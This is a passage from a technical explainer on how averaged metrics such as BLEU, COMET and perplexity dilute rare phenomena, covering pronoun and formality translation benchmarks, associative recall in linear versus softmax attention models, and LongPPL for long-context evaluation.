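If someone marked every subtitle line right or wrong, and context affected only the gender cases, dilution would reduce this 25.2-point gain to about 0.16 points. If DeepL's two versions differed in correctness on 35% of the gender cases and no other lines, detecting the gain with 80% power would take about 6,600 lines. If they also differed on 10% of the other lines, it would take about 300,000. The true average gain is probably even smaller, because the test items cover the grammatical forms equally, while ordinary text has more cases where *es* is correct and a guess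 succeeds.

| German phenomenon | Share of subtitle lines | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Gain averaged over all lines | COMET on the selected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.65% | 48.1% | 73.3% | 0.16 points | 0.23 → 0.31 |
| Ellipsis | 0.02% | 7.8% | 40.0% | 0.006 points | −0.27 → 0.04 |
| Formality | 17% | 44.0% | 53.6% | 1.7 points | 0.32 → 0.32 |

Whether such a small average gain matters depends on the use. Wicks and Post argue that a 1% error rate is very high for a system that translates at scale. But earlier that year, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), both at Microsoft, had conceded in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* that the opposite view is reasonable. They noted that commercial systems had succeeded while translating sentences separately, so these errors might not justify more complicated software.

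### Dilution inside a sentence

Formality is common in subtitles because people constantly address one another, and every selected item contains a relevant pronoun. Even so, COMET stayed at 0.32 on these items while accuracy rose by 9.6 points. In Polish and Portuguese, accuracy rose by 6.3 and 7.1 points, also with no change in COMET.

Selecting the right sentences therefore does not remove all the dilution. The word of interest is still only one of perhaps ten in its sentence, and a metric that scores the whole sentence mixes it with the others. Every sentence in ContraPro contains a relevant pronoun, yet the system with a 16-point lead in accuracy was only 0.8 BLEU points ahead of the baseline.

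The number of words cannot be the whole explanation, though, because an ellipsis error is often one wrong verb, and COMET rose by 0.31 on those items. Per point of accuracy, that is about three times the change on gender, while formality produced no measurable change. Wicks and Post suspect that COMET represents polite and familiar forms in much the same way, since it penalizes synonyms only lightly. They found that the improvement did raise the score on a word-overlap metric. COMET seems to weight words by how much they change the meaning, which is sensible for general quality but makes it a poor measure of formality.

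Short sentences reduce this problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) argue that ordinary whole-sentence metrics are good enough for their English–French test because its sentences have so many pronouns. A typical one is *C'est chouette de la voir enfin* ("It feels great to finally see it"), where the critical pronoun is one of six words. The argument would not apply to news sentences of twenty words or more.

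### Choosing a translation and producing one

A ContraPro score measures only how often a system ranks the right sentence above two near-copies. When the same system translates freely, it may produce a different sentence with the wrong pronoun. Müller and colleagues noted this limit. They also noted that the test gives the system the correct German context, whereas in real use it relies on its own translation of the earlier lines, which may contain mistakes.

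Post and Junczys-Dowmunt converted ContraPro and similar sets into tests of generation. The system translates the English text, and a script counts a success if the output contains the right word and none of the wrong ones. Many of the document-level systems they tested were extremely good at picking the right sentence but failed to produce the right pronoun.

Matching words this way can produce errors. German has two common words for a curtain, the masculine *Vorhang* and the feminine *Gardine*. If the reference has *Vorhang* and the system chose *Gardine*, *sie* is correct but the script will mark it wrong. The looser rule in the DeepL test, which accepted the expected word anywhere in the output, can also mark a wrong translation correct, because a *sie* that means "she" or "they" would count. Such errors should affect DeepL about equally with and without context, so they are unlikely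 to explain a gain of 25 points, but they make small differences hard to trust. Guillou and Hardmeier, who created PROTEST, found in 2018 that automatic pronoun metrics often didn't match human judgments, largely because a good translation can use a different pronoun from the reference.

Human judges avoid the problem but cost more. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) examines pronouns that Chinese leaves out but English needs. The researchers tried an automatic metric, but after inspecting the results they judged its validity to be low and had people do the scoring instead. They did not measure general translation quality because earlier work had shown it to be high.

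### Shortcuts and faulty items

A system can also choose the right pronoun by relying on the wrong cues. In *ContraCAT*, Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues (2020) trained a Transformer on pairs of consecutive subtitles, which scored 75.4% on ContraPro. They then changed the context in ways that should not have affected the answer. Putting "it is true:" in front of the previous sentence lowered the score to 63.5%. Giving the antecedent an owner, so that "the voice" became "Maria's voice", lowered it from 73% to 58% on the 3,838 items where the change was possible. Replacing a German noun with a synonym of another gender, and changing the correct pronoun to match, lowered the score by about 6 points.

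They also wrote simple sentences to test each skill involved separately. The system identified the gender of German nouns with 94% accuracy, but it was much worse at deciding which noun "it" referred to. In "The cat ate the cookie. It was hungry," only the cat can be hungry, but on items like this the system was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing between the two nouns at random. When a sentence mentioned a person and an animal, the system always defaulted to *es*.

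These results show that a ContraPro score overstates how well a system works out references. They do not show that the score is meaningless, because the system still did better than one without context after every change. A shortcut is also useful for translating real subtitles if it usually gives the correct translation.

A second experiment in the same study shows that a single targeted set can miss a serious decline. Stojanovski and colleagues gave their system extra training to counter its preference for *es*, and its ContraPro score rose to 85.3%. But "it" can also refer to a whole event, as in "It came as a surprise," and then only *es* is correct. Accuracy on such sentences fell from 96% to 46%. ContraPro excludes event references by design, so its score did not reflect this drop, and BLEU on the ContraPro sentences rose slightly.

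Some items are faulty because software selected them. Wicks and Post checked 100 of their English–French gender items by hand and found 92 correct, 3 doubtful and 5 wrong. Their rules rejected 5,997 of the 12,000 items in ContraPro, including about a quarter of those with *er* or *sie* and more than three quarters of those with *es*. Many of the *es* items were sentences like "It was your duty", where "it" does not stand for any earlier noun.

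This probably made the differences between systems on ContraPro look too small. A system that always guesses *es* gets such items right without any context, so both systems pass most of them. On *er* and *sie* alone, the best system in 2018 led the baseline by an average of about 22 points instead of 16. Wicks and Post likewise saw no reason why errors in their own set would favour the version of DeepL with context.

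### Large language models

Language models normally process whole passages, so missing context no longer forces them to guess. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested four small open models on ContraPro with five sentences of context. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 69.9%, Gemma 3 1B 73.4%, EuroLLM 1.7B 84.8% and EuroLLM 9B 87.8%. All four scored well above the 60% that the best system reached in 2018, but their scores differed by up to 18 points.

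A model's score on pronoun translation is a poor guide to how well it uses context in other ways. The larger EuroLLM model scores 3 points higher than the smaller one on the pronoun benchmark ContraPro, but on a contrastive version of ctxpro's German ellipsis items it scored 58.1%, while the smaller model scored 88.0%. The wrong answers in that version are randomly chosen words, and some are implausible, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

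Scores are lower when models have to write the translation. In *You Are What You Train*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) trained Tower, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on ordinary subtitles. Tower then translated 63.6% of ctxpro's German gender cases and 29.6% of its ellipsis cases correctly. Adding more examples of German gender to the training data raised accuracy on gender by 7.6 points but on ellipsis by only 1. In another experiment, they gave a smaller translation model extra training on sentences where context mattered most. Averaged over languages, its accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ellipsis and 1.9 on gender, but its BLEU score fell by half a point, so the training would have seemed harmful if judged by BLEU alone.

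Larger models do better, at least on an easier test in which they choose between a right and a wrong translation. Ataee and colleagues tested 12 language models this way on 200 hand-written English–French pronoun items. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o was right 97% of the time on the half reserved for testing and 88% on the half used to develop the prompts. Each half has only 100 items, in groups of four similar sentences, so the difference may be mostly chance. An older translation system without such reasoning scored 64% on the test half. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of these studies includes a current frontier model. The gap in accuracy clearly persists among small models but may be nearly closed among the best ones.

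Overall scores can still miss improvements in pronoun translation. In 2026, Maka and colleagues adjusted a single attention head in EuroLLM 1.7B, one of 384 components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. ContraPro accuracy rose by 2.7 points from 83.1%, which removed about a sixth of the errors. But on 10,000 random subtitle lines, BLEU went from 21.41 to 21.33 and COMET from 0.7862 to 0.7857. These scores barely changed because the relevant cases are rare. By Ctxpro's frequency estimate, a sample of that size contains about 65 gender cases, and a gain of 2.7 points on them would correct fewer than two pronouns.

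Human ratings can miss differences too. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) made mixed documents by combining segments from English–Korean translations by nine systems and one human. Ten professional translators rated each segment out of 100 with the whole document in view. Documents by a single translator averaged 86.1 and mixed ones 86.9, and 14 automatic metrics also gave the two kinds equivalent scores. But in a separate test, raters asked which of two passages read like the work of one translator chose correctly 87% of the time.

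Kim and colleagues blame the rating procedure, which collects a score for each segment and has no place to record a clash between two segments. Dilution could produce the same result if only a few segments in each mixed document clashed with their neighbours. Kim and colleagues did not count the clashes, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

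## Language models that differ in recalling what they have just read

To translate "it" correctly, a system has to find a noun in an earlier sentence. Language models, which predict the next word of a text, face a similar task whenever a text returns to something it has already mentioned. If a passage begins "Hakuna Matata! It means no worries for the rest of your days!" and later continues with "Hakuna Matata means no", the next word is almost certainly "worries". A model that wasn't trained on the phrase can still predict this by finding the earlier "no" and repeating the word that followed it. Researchers call this associative recall, which means using a partial cue to retrieve something that appeared with it before.

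Evaluators usually compare language models by their loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.40 nats is a perplexity of about 11, the same as guessing evenly among 11 tokens. Lower is better for both. Both are computed over every token in the text, so a difference in recall that affects only a few tokens changes them little.

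### Two kinds of memory

Most large language models use softmax attention. For every earlier token, the model stores a key, used for matching, and a value, which holds the token's content. At each new token, it compares a query with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving most of the weight to those whose keys best match the query. This makes an exact match easy to find even hundreds of tokens back, but memory and computation per token grow with the length of the text.

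Linear attention replaces the growing list with a table of numbers, S, whose size never changes. If token t has key k, value v and query q, the simplest version updates the table and reads from it like this:

S(t) = S(t−1) + k·vᵀ, output = S(t)ᵀ·q

Each token now takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but all the stored pairs share one table and interfere with each other. Most newer designs also erase some old content to make room, and may lose a name that is needed later in the text.

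### Tracing the gap in 2023

The Hakuna Matata example comes from Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*. They pretrained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, some using attention and most using gated convolutions. A gated convolution combines earlier tokens using weights that depend on each token's distance, and multiplies the result by a signal computed from the input. Earlier papers had described such models as competitive with attention, but Arora and colleagues found a small perplexity gap between the two and wanted to know which tokens caused it.

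Ordinary text has no labels showing where a model needs recall, so the researchers used a simple rule. A token counts as a recall token if it completes a pair of adjacent tokens that appeared earlier in the passage and that pair occurred at most 1,250 times in the 10 billion tokens of training data. The limit excludes common pairs such as "of the", which a model can predict without recalling the earlier occurrence.

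By this rule, 6.4% of tokens in the Pile, a large public text collection, were recall tokens. On average, they explained 82% of the gap between gated convolutions and attention. The formula for each pair of models was:

share of the gap = p × (loss difference on recall tokens) / (loss difference on all tokens)

Here p is the frequency of recall tokens. The numerator is the f·d term of the dilution formula, and the denominator is D. The result is the fraction of the gap that would close if the weaker model matched the attention model on recall tokens and stayed the same elsewhere. The calculation must use losses because perplexities do not add up in this way.

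The table applies it to the attention model with 125 million parameters and to Hyena, a slightly larger gated convolution. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities.

| Tokens | Share | Attention, perplexity | Hyena, perplexity | Hyena's loss minus attention's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall tokens | 6.4% | 2.16 | 5.00 | +0.839 nats |
| Other tokens | 93.6% | 12.45 | 12.28 | −0.014 nats |
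| All tokens | 100% | 11.01 | 11.60 | +0.052 nats |

On recall tokens, which made up 6.4% of all tokens, attention typically gave the right answer more than twice the probability that Hyena did, a difference of 0.839 nats. Averaged over all tokens, that difference shrinks to 0.064 × 0.839, or 0.054 nats. Attention's overall lead was 0.052 nats, so recall tokens account for 103% of it, which Arora and colleagues report as 100% because they cap the result. The share exceeds 100% because Hyena was slightly better on the other tokens.

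The published figures are slightly inconsistent, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Weighting the two groups by their shares of tokens gives a total gap of 0.041 nats instead of 0.052, and the recall tokens would then account for about 130% of the gap.

The 82% matches the plain average of nine results, which cover three gated designs at three sizes and range from 58% to 100%. At 1.4 billion parameters and with more training data, recall tokens accounted for only 40% of Hyena's gap, because Hyena had also fallen behind on the other tokens. But recall was still a serious weakness at that size. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while the Hyena model, which was twenty times as large, had 3.43.

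A further experiment by Arora and colleagues strengthens the case that poor recall caused the gap. Calculating how much of the gap falls on recall tokens can't prove this, since those tokens might be hard for some other reason. The researchers took a simple gated convolution with a perplexity of 12.90 and added attention to three of its layers, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the passage. Perplexity fell to 11.06, almost the same as the attention model's 11.01. Adding attention at randomly chosen tokens lowered it only to 12.13.

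### A concentrated test that was too easy

Researchers already had a targeted test for associative recall. A model saw a list of pairs, such as letters with digits, followed by one of the letters, and had to give the matching digit. Every item required recall, so dilution could not have hidden a difference between models. Gated convolutions had solved the test perfectly at most sequence lengths.

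Arora and colleagues concluded that the test was unlike real text. It had a single query in a fixed position and a vocabulary of at most 40 tokens. A real passage can require many recalls over varying distances, with tens of thousands of possible tokens. Their replacement, multi-query associative recall, has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and includes queries about several pairs in each sequence. After "A 4 B 3 C 6", for example, the queries might be C, A and B, and the answers 6, 4 and 3.

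Attention models with an internal width of 64 solved this test at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. Including the phenomenon in every test item therefore exposes a difference only if the items are also hard enough, and hard in the same way as ordinary use.

### A reversal in 2026

In 2023, gated models were still weak enough at recall to be worse on average. Newer designs have improved at both recall and predicting other tokens, and one of them is now better on average.

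Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. One used softmax attention and four used versions of linear attention. The best of the four was Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). It fades each part of its table at a separate rate, and before storing a new value it subtracts some of what the table already holds under the same key.

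They applied the 2023 rule to 16 million tokens of text the models had not seen, and it classified 1.7% of them as recall tokens. The table combines their counts and losses. Its last column multiplies each difference by the share of tokens it applies to.

| Tokens | Count | Share | Softmax loss | KDA's loss minus softmax's | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other tokens | 15,712,918 | 98.3% | 2.39 | −0.02 | −0.020 |
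| Recall, earlier mention 1–511 tokens back | 226,922 | 1.4% | 0.77 | +0.07 | +0.001 |
| Recall, earlier mention at least 512 tokens back | 46,148 | 0.3% | 1.45 | +0.33 | +0.001 |
| All tokens | 15,985,988 | 100% | 2.36 | −0.018 | −0.018 |

The bottom row is a calculation from rounded figures, not a published result. KDA beats softmax attention by about 0.018 nats on average, but it is worse by 0.12 nats on recall tokens overall and by 0.33 nats when the earlier mention is at least 512 tokens back. The average therefore reverses the models' ranking on the target phenomenon. Given the rounding, KDA's average lead could be anywhere from 0.013 to 0.023 nats, but KDA would still be ahead.

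A lead of 0.018 nats means that KDA typically gives the right token 1.8% more probability than softmax attention does, but on distant recall tokens it gives 28% less. For the two averages to be equal, KDA's deficit on recall tokens would have to grow from 0.12 to about 1.15 nats, and it would then give those tokens less than a third of the probability that softmax attention does.

Another training run might change the small average lead, and the memory design may not fully explain it, because the models do not have exactly the same number of parameters. The deficit on distant recall is much larger and appeared in all four linear models, ranging from 0.33 to 0.56 nats.

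Which model is better depends on the text. If KDA's two differences from softmax attention stayed the same, softmax attention would have the lower average loss once recall tokens made up more than about 14% of the text, or about 6% if all of them were distant. Source code repeats variable names, so it should be closer to those levels than educational web pages are.

The 2023 formula gives very different results here. The other three linear models are worse than softmax attention on average, but recall tokens explain only about 7% to 20% of their gaps. For KDA, the share is negative, which has no useful meaning. Calculating a share works well when one weakness causes most of the gap, but not when gains and losses partly cancel, so an evaluator should also report the separate differences.

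Part of the change comes from the frequency of recall tokens, which depends on the text and on the tokenizer that divides it into tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that recall tokens made up 3.8% of tokens in a reduced version of the Pile, and 4.3% when they used the same kind of tokenizer as the 2023 study. They suggest that differences in the text may explain the remaining gap from the 2023 study's 6.4%.

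### Larger models

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) found a similar pattern in models with one billion parameters. They compared a transformer, which uses attention throughout, with a purely recurrent model, which has a fixed-size memory and no attention. Late in training, the two models had roughly equal average loss, but the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence. It made up for this with lower loss on nouns, verbs and other content words that did not repeat an earlier phrase.

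A third model, a hybrid of the two designs, avoided the trade-off. It had the lowest loss on the content words and did about as well as the transformer on repeated sequences. Li and Merrill recommend reporting losses for such subsets alongside the usual average. This adds almost no computation, because an ordinary evaluation already computes a loss for every token.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that the weakness also persists in models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. On 13 standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, an improved linear model averaged 68.0% and a transformer of the same size 66.9%. On tests of finding information in a supplied document, the transformer scored 64.7% and the linear model 61.3%.

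Allen-Zhu also gave the models a few short statements of people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. With only 500 tokens of unrelated text, every linear model scored below the transformers of its size, even though the training setup, if anything, favoured the linear models. Allen-Zhu suggests that standard benchmarks miss this difference because they mostly test knowledge stored in a model's weights, which linear models acquire well, and seldom require finding a fact in the input.

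### Why ordinary questions hid the gap

Lindqvist and Orvieto's models scored about the same on four question-answering datasets, with KDA averaging 30.2% and softmax attention 29.3%. Each question is about a supplied document that contains the answer, so one might have expected the scores to reveal poor recall.

They then replaced each question with the four words immediately before the answer in the document. In their example, a document mentions that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen. The ordinary prompt asks where Maya left it, while the exact-prefix prompt is "her notebook in the". With exact prefixes, the averages rose to 52.6% for KDA and 68.7% for softmax attention, so KDA went from leading by one point to trailing by 16.

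A correct answer can also come from what a model learned in training. To rule this out, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer throughout each document with random words of similar length. In a passage about the film *Labyrinth*, for instance, "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check", and a model scored only if it gave the new, absurd answer. The results for 1,190 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, were:

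| Prompt | Softmax attention | KDA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 16.4% | 14.4% | 2.0 points |
| Four words before the answer | 73.8% | 60.3% | 13.5 points |

The larger difference is about 160 questions, which is significant by McNemar's test no matter how many questions the models disagreed on. The smaller difference is about 24 questions, which would be significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 150 questions.

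Ordinary questions hid the gap because they require more than recall. A model first has to work out what the question means and which part of the document is relevant, and models this small often fail at that. If both models fail before retrieving anything, the item cannot show which one retrieves better. After the substitution, both models also gave the original answer to 13% to 15% of the ordinary questions, although it no longer appeared in the document. Every item had its answer in the text, but exact recall decided the result on only some of them, so the difference between the models was still diluted.

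Results on two other datasets support this explanation. The task is to extract details from web pages and medical-device documents, and the ordinary prompts end in a label such as "director:". That label often comes before the answer in the document too, so the prompt supplies a nearly matching cue. Softmax attention led by 52.1% to 21.0% on these datasets without any change to the prompts.

Which score is more relevant depends on the task. The exact-prefix score matters more for tasks that continue or copy existing text, such as filling in forms or reusing names in code. The ordinary score matters more for questions about a document, because the person asking seldom knows the four words before the answer.

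### Rare in testing and rare in training

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, so dilution affects learning as well as measurement. If KDA closed its gap on recall tokens, its average loss would fall by only about 0.002 nats. Lindqvist and Orvieto argue that ordinary text therefore gives linear models a weak training signal for recall, even though they have enough memory for it.

Their evidence about capacity is strong. They trained a single layer, with a table the size of those in their language models, directly on multi-query recall. The layer retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a sequence of 16,000 tokens. They also tested whether DeltaNet, another linear model, could reproduce a passage of 2,048 tokens it had just read. It predicted 56% of the tokens correctly, compared with about 50% when it had no passage to copy, while softmax attention reached 95.4%. After extra training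 on copying, DeltaNet predicted 99.8% correctly on passages twice as long, with no increase in memory.

That training reduced DeltaNet's accuracy on text with no earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore looked for milder ways to emphasise recall during the last 20% of ordinary training.

One was repetition, which meant copying passages averaging 64 tokens to later points in the same text, with a target of 10% copied tokens. This raised the share of recall tokens from 1.7% to 2.9%. Another was to reweight the loss so that some tokens counted up to five times as much as others. The simplest version gave more weight to the recall tokens. Another version, adapted from a loss called LongCE, gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with the full context than with at most the last 512 tokens. The table shows the results for KDA.

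| Model and training | Average loss | Question answering | Document extraction | Exact-prefix prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard | 2.344 | 30.2% | 21.0% | 43.6% |
| KDA, recall tokens count five times | 2.360 | 31.8% | 23.6% | 49.5% |
| KDA, repetition | 2.356 | 30.7% | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| KDA, context-based weights | 2.377 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 51.7% |
| KDA, repetition and context-based weights | 2.398 | 35.1% | 39.1% | 66.1% |
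| Softmax attention, standard | about 2.36 | 29.3% | 52.1% | 68.3% |

The combined method nearly doubled KDA's score on document extraction and brought it close to softmax attention on exact-prefix prompts. On distant recall tokens, it moved KDA from 0.33 nats behind the standard softmax model to 0.15 nats ahead. But it also raised the average loss by 0.054 nats, three times KDA's original lead. An evaluator who looked only at average loss would conclude that the change had made KDA worse and that softmax attention was now the better model.

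That comparison makes KDA look better than it is, because softmax attention also improves with the same training. When both models were trained this way, softmax attention was still ahead by 0.22 nats on distant recall tokens. The method therefore removed about a third of the gap between equally trained models.

Using the combined method throughout training raised KDA's extraction score further, to 48.9%. It raised perplexity on two standard language-modelling tests by about as much as using the method only at the end. But Lindqvist and Orvieto ran each KDA setting only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The method also didn't always help. When they asked Gated DeltaNet, another linear model, for a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of ordinary text, the combined method lowered its accuracy from 72% to 4% with one prompt format and raised it from 62% to 88% with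 another.

The experiments show that stronger training on recall helps, but scarcity cannot be the only cause of the weakness, because softmax attention learned to copy from the same text with the same few recall tokens. The design of linear attention evidently makes recall harder to learn, as Lindqvist and Orvieto also say.

### Looser kinds of recall

Counting recall tokens five times raises their weight in training from 1.7% to about 8%, yet it improved the benchmarks less than the context-based weights did. One likely reason is that the marking rule covers only exact repetition, so it misses a phrase repeated with a synonym. Arora and colleagues give the example of a writer who finds an iPhone too expensive, buys an Android phone and later calls it "much cheaper". Predicting "cheaper" depends on remembering the earlier remark about cost, but no pair of words has to repeat. Lindqvist and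 Orvieto also cite earlier work in which perplexity on repeated phrases tracked long-context benchmark scores much less closely than LongPPL did. LongPPL is perplexity computed on tokens that benefit from long context.

The rule's narrowness also limits what we can conclude about KDA from the reversal. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked separately at rare words that reappeared after at least 512 tokens. KDA was 0.52 nats worse than softmax attention when the preceding word was the same as at the first mention, but only 0.02 nats worse when it was different. KDA is weak at using an exact cue to retrieve a distant passage, but these figures give little reason to think that it is equally poor at remembering what a text is about.

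## Perplexity as a test of long-context ability

By 2023, developers were releasing language models that could take in more than 100,000 tokens at once, about the length of a novel. To show that a model could use so much text, they usually reported its perplexity on whole books. Few tests had questions about documents that long, whereas measuring perplexity requires only the text. Perplexity also kept falling as models received more of the preceding text, which looked like evidence that they were using the additional text.

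Perplexity does detect one important failure, which is that many models break down when a text is longer than those they were trained on. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, had a perplexity above 100 on arithmetic inputs of 16,384 tokens. A standard repair, which rescales the position numbers to the range the model knows, lowered this to about 15. But the model still could not do the task. Its perplexity on the digits of the answer was about 16, worse than the 10 it would have scored by guessing evenly among the ten digits.

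Perplexity on books remains in use. *Jet-Long* (2026), which presents a method for extending context, reports it at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The paper also reports scores on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding a number hidden in a long text.

### Low perplexity without long-context ability

In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), Hu, Huang and colleagues tested three models that accept at least 100,000 tokens. They measured average loss on 50 books, with up to 76,000 tokens of context, and then gave the models three kinds of long-document task. In the retrieval task, a model read 3,200 lines naming people and their cats and had to recall one cat's name.

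| Model | Loss on books | Meeting summaries (word overlap) | Questions about stories (F1) | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 1.878 | 19.8 | 16.8 | 6.5% |
| LongLoRA | 2.002 | 21.5 | 18.4 | 48.5% |
| Yi | 2.069 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 38.0% |
| Llama 2, limited to 4,000 tokens | 1.935 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

YaRN had the lowest loss and by far the worst retrieval. LongLoRA was best on all three tasks, but its loss was higher than that of Llama 2, the model it was adapted from, which could use only the last 4,000 tokens.

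Three models are too few to establish how loss and task scores relate in general, but a second study by the same group shows why loss is a weak guide to long-context ability. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the context available to the same three models on six books. Increasing it from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the loss by only 0.06 to 0.08 nats, so ignoring everything beyond the last 4,000 tokens would raise a model's loss by only about that much. YaRN's lead over LongLoRA in the first study was larger, at 0.12 nats. A model that predicts slightly better from nearby words can therefore have the lower loss without using distant text at all.

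### Finding the tokens that need distant text

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) considered whether token probabilities are a poor measure of long-context ability or a good measure that averaging hides. They tested this with LongEval, in which a model reads a long list of labelled numbers and has to report one of them. In a reply such as "The <REGISTER_CONTENT> in line tender-clause is <45129>", only the digits depend on the list, and the model can copy the rest from the question.

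As the list grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, Yi-6B's accuracy fell from 100% to 48%. Its perplexity rose from 1.49 to 2.08 on the digits but hardly changed on the other tokens (2.15 to 2.24). CLEX-7B's accuracy fell from 82% to 24%, while its perplexity rose from 1.31 to 2.59 on the digits and from 2.22 to 2.24 on the other tokens. The probabilities reflected the decline only on the few tokens that required the list.

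Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues designed a way to find such tokens, which they call key tokens:

1. A reference model that handles long text well predicts each token of a document from all the preceding text.
2. The same model predicts each token again from only the last K tokens. Their main experiments use K = 4,096.
3. The long-short difference is the log-probability from step 1 minus the log-probability from step 2.
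4. A token counts as a key token if this difference is above 2 and its log-probability in step 1 is above −2.

The first threshold requires the token to be at least 7.4 times as probable with the full context as with the short one. The second requires a probability of at least 13.5% with the full context, which removes tokens that are still hard to predict. On LongEval, the long-short difference alone separated answer tokens from the others with 85.6% accuracy, and using both thresholds raised the accuracy to 98.2%.

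LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under evaluation on the key tokens alone:

LongPPL = exp(average of −log P(key token | full context))

An invented example shows the effect. A long report names Halvorsen as its inspector on the first page, lists twenty towns due for inspection, and mentions that most visits take place in spring. The sentence "Halvorsen visited Bergen in March" appears much later. Each word counts as one token, and the table gives the probability of each.

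| Token | Reference, full context | Reference, last K tokens | Long-short difference | Key token? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.09 | yes | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| visited | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Bergen | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.91 | no, still too hard | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 | no | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| March | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | no | 0.16 | 0.20 |

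Both models have a perplexity of 6.9 on the whole sentence, because the five probabilities have the same product. On the only key token, model A has a LongPPL of 2 and model B a LongPPL of 20. Model B matches model A overall only because it gives the other four tokens much higher probabilities. If only one token in 170 were a key token, which is realistic for government reports, probabilities just 1.4% higher on the other tokens would offset the same gap.

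### How well LongPPL predicts benchmark scores

Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three benchmarks: LongEval, RULER and LongBench, a mixture of question answering, summarization and other tasks. A useful measure should correlate strongly and negatively with these scores, since lower perplexity is better.

| Tokens used for perplexity | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
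|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Repeated phrases of three or more words | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Key tokens, chosen by Qwen2-72B | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| Key tokens, chosen by Llama-3.1-8B | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |
| Key tokens, chosen by Mistral Large 2 | −0.79 | −0.91 | −0.96 |

The second row resembles the recall tokens of the previous section, and it predicts the benchmarks much worse than key tokens do. The threshold for hard tokens was also essential. Without it, the correlations were between −0.34 and 0.11.

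Nine models are enough to show that LongPPL works well for this group, but too few to show that ordinary perplexity is useless. With a sample this small, its measured correlation of −0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6.

The comparison also put ordinary perplexity at a disadvantage because the models use different tokenizers. A larger vocabulary divides a text into fewer, longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. The five models with vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens had perplexities from 3.67 to 4.47, while the four with larger vocabularies had perplexities from 4.97 to 5.42. Part of the ranking therefore reflects differences in tokenization rather than in how well the models predict text.

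In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training all their models on the same text with the same tokenizer. The models combine attention and recurrent layers. They found that recurrent layers tend to learn retrieval first, which leaves attention layers little training pressure to learn it. To counter this, they froze the recurrent layers early in training. The table shows four models with 400 million parameters, using two kinds of recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Gated Linear Attention (GLA).

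| Model | Average loss | LongPPL | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, standard training | 3.195 | 152.8 | 12.3% |
| GDN, recurrent layers frozen early | 3.162 | 11.8 | 25.4% |
| GLA, standard training | 3.291 | 32.7 | 24.0% |
| GLA, recurrent layers frozen early | 3.211 | 13.3 | 28.5% |

After standard training, GDN had the lower loss, but GLA scored almost twice as high on RULER. LongPPL ranked these two models in the same order as RULER. It did not do so for the two models with early freezing, where GDN had the better LongPPL but GLA had the better RULER score.

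Ordinary loss works better when models differ mainly in size. In the same study, six models with a third kind of recurrent layer ranged from 180 million to 1 billion parameters. With standard training, each larger model had a lower loss and a higher RULER score than the one before. Perplexity can also track a single model's progress. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that one model's perplexity on long texts fell steadily during long-context training, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training tokens.

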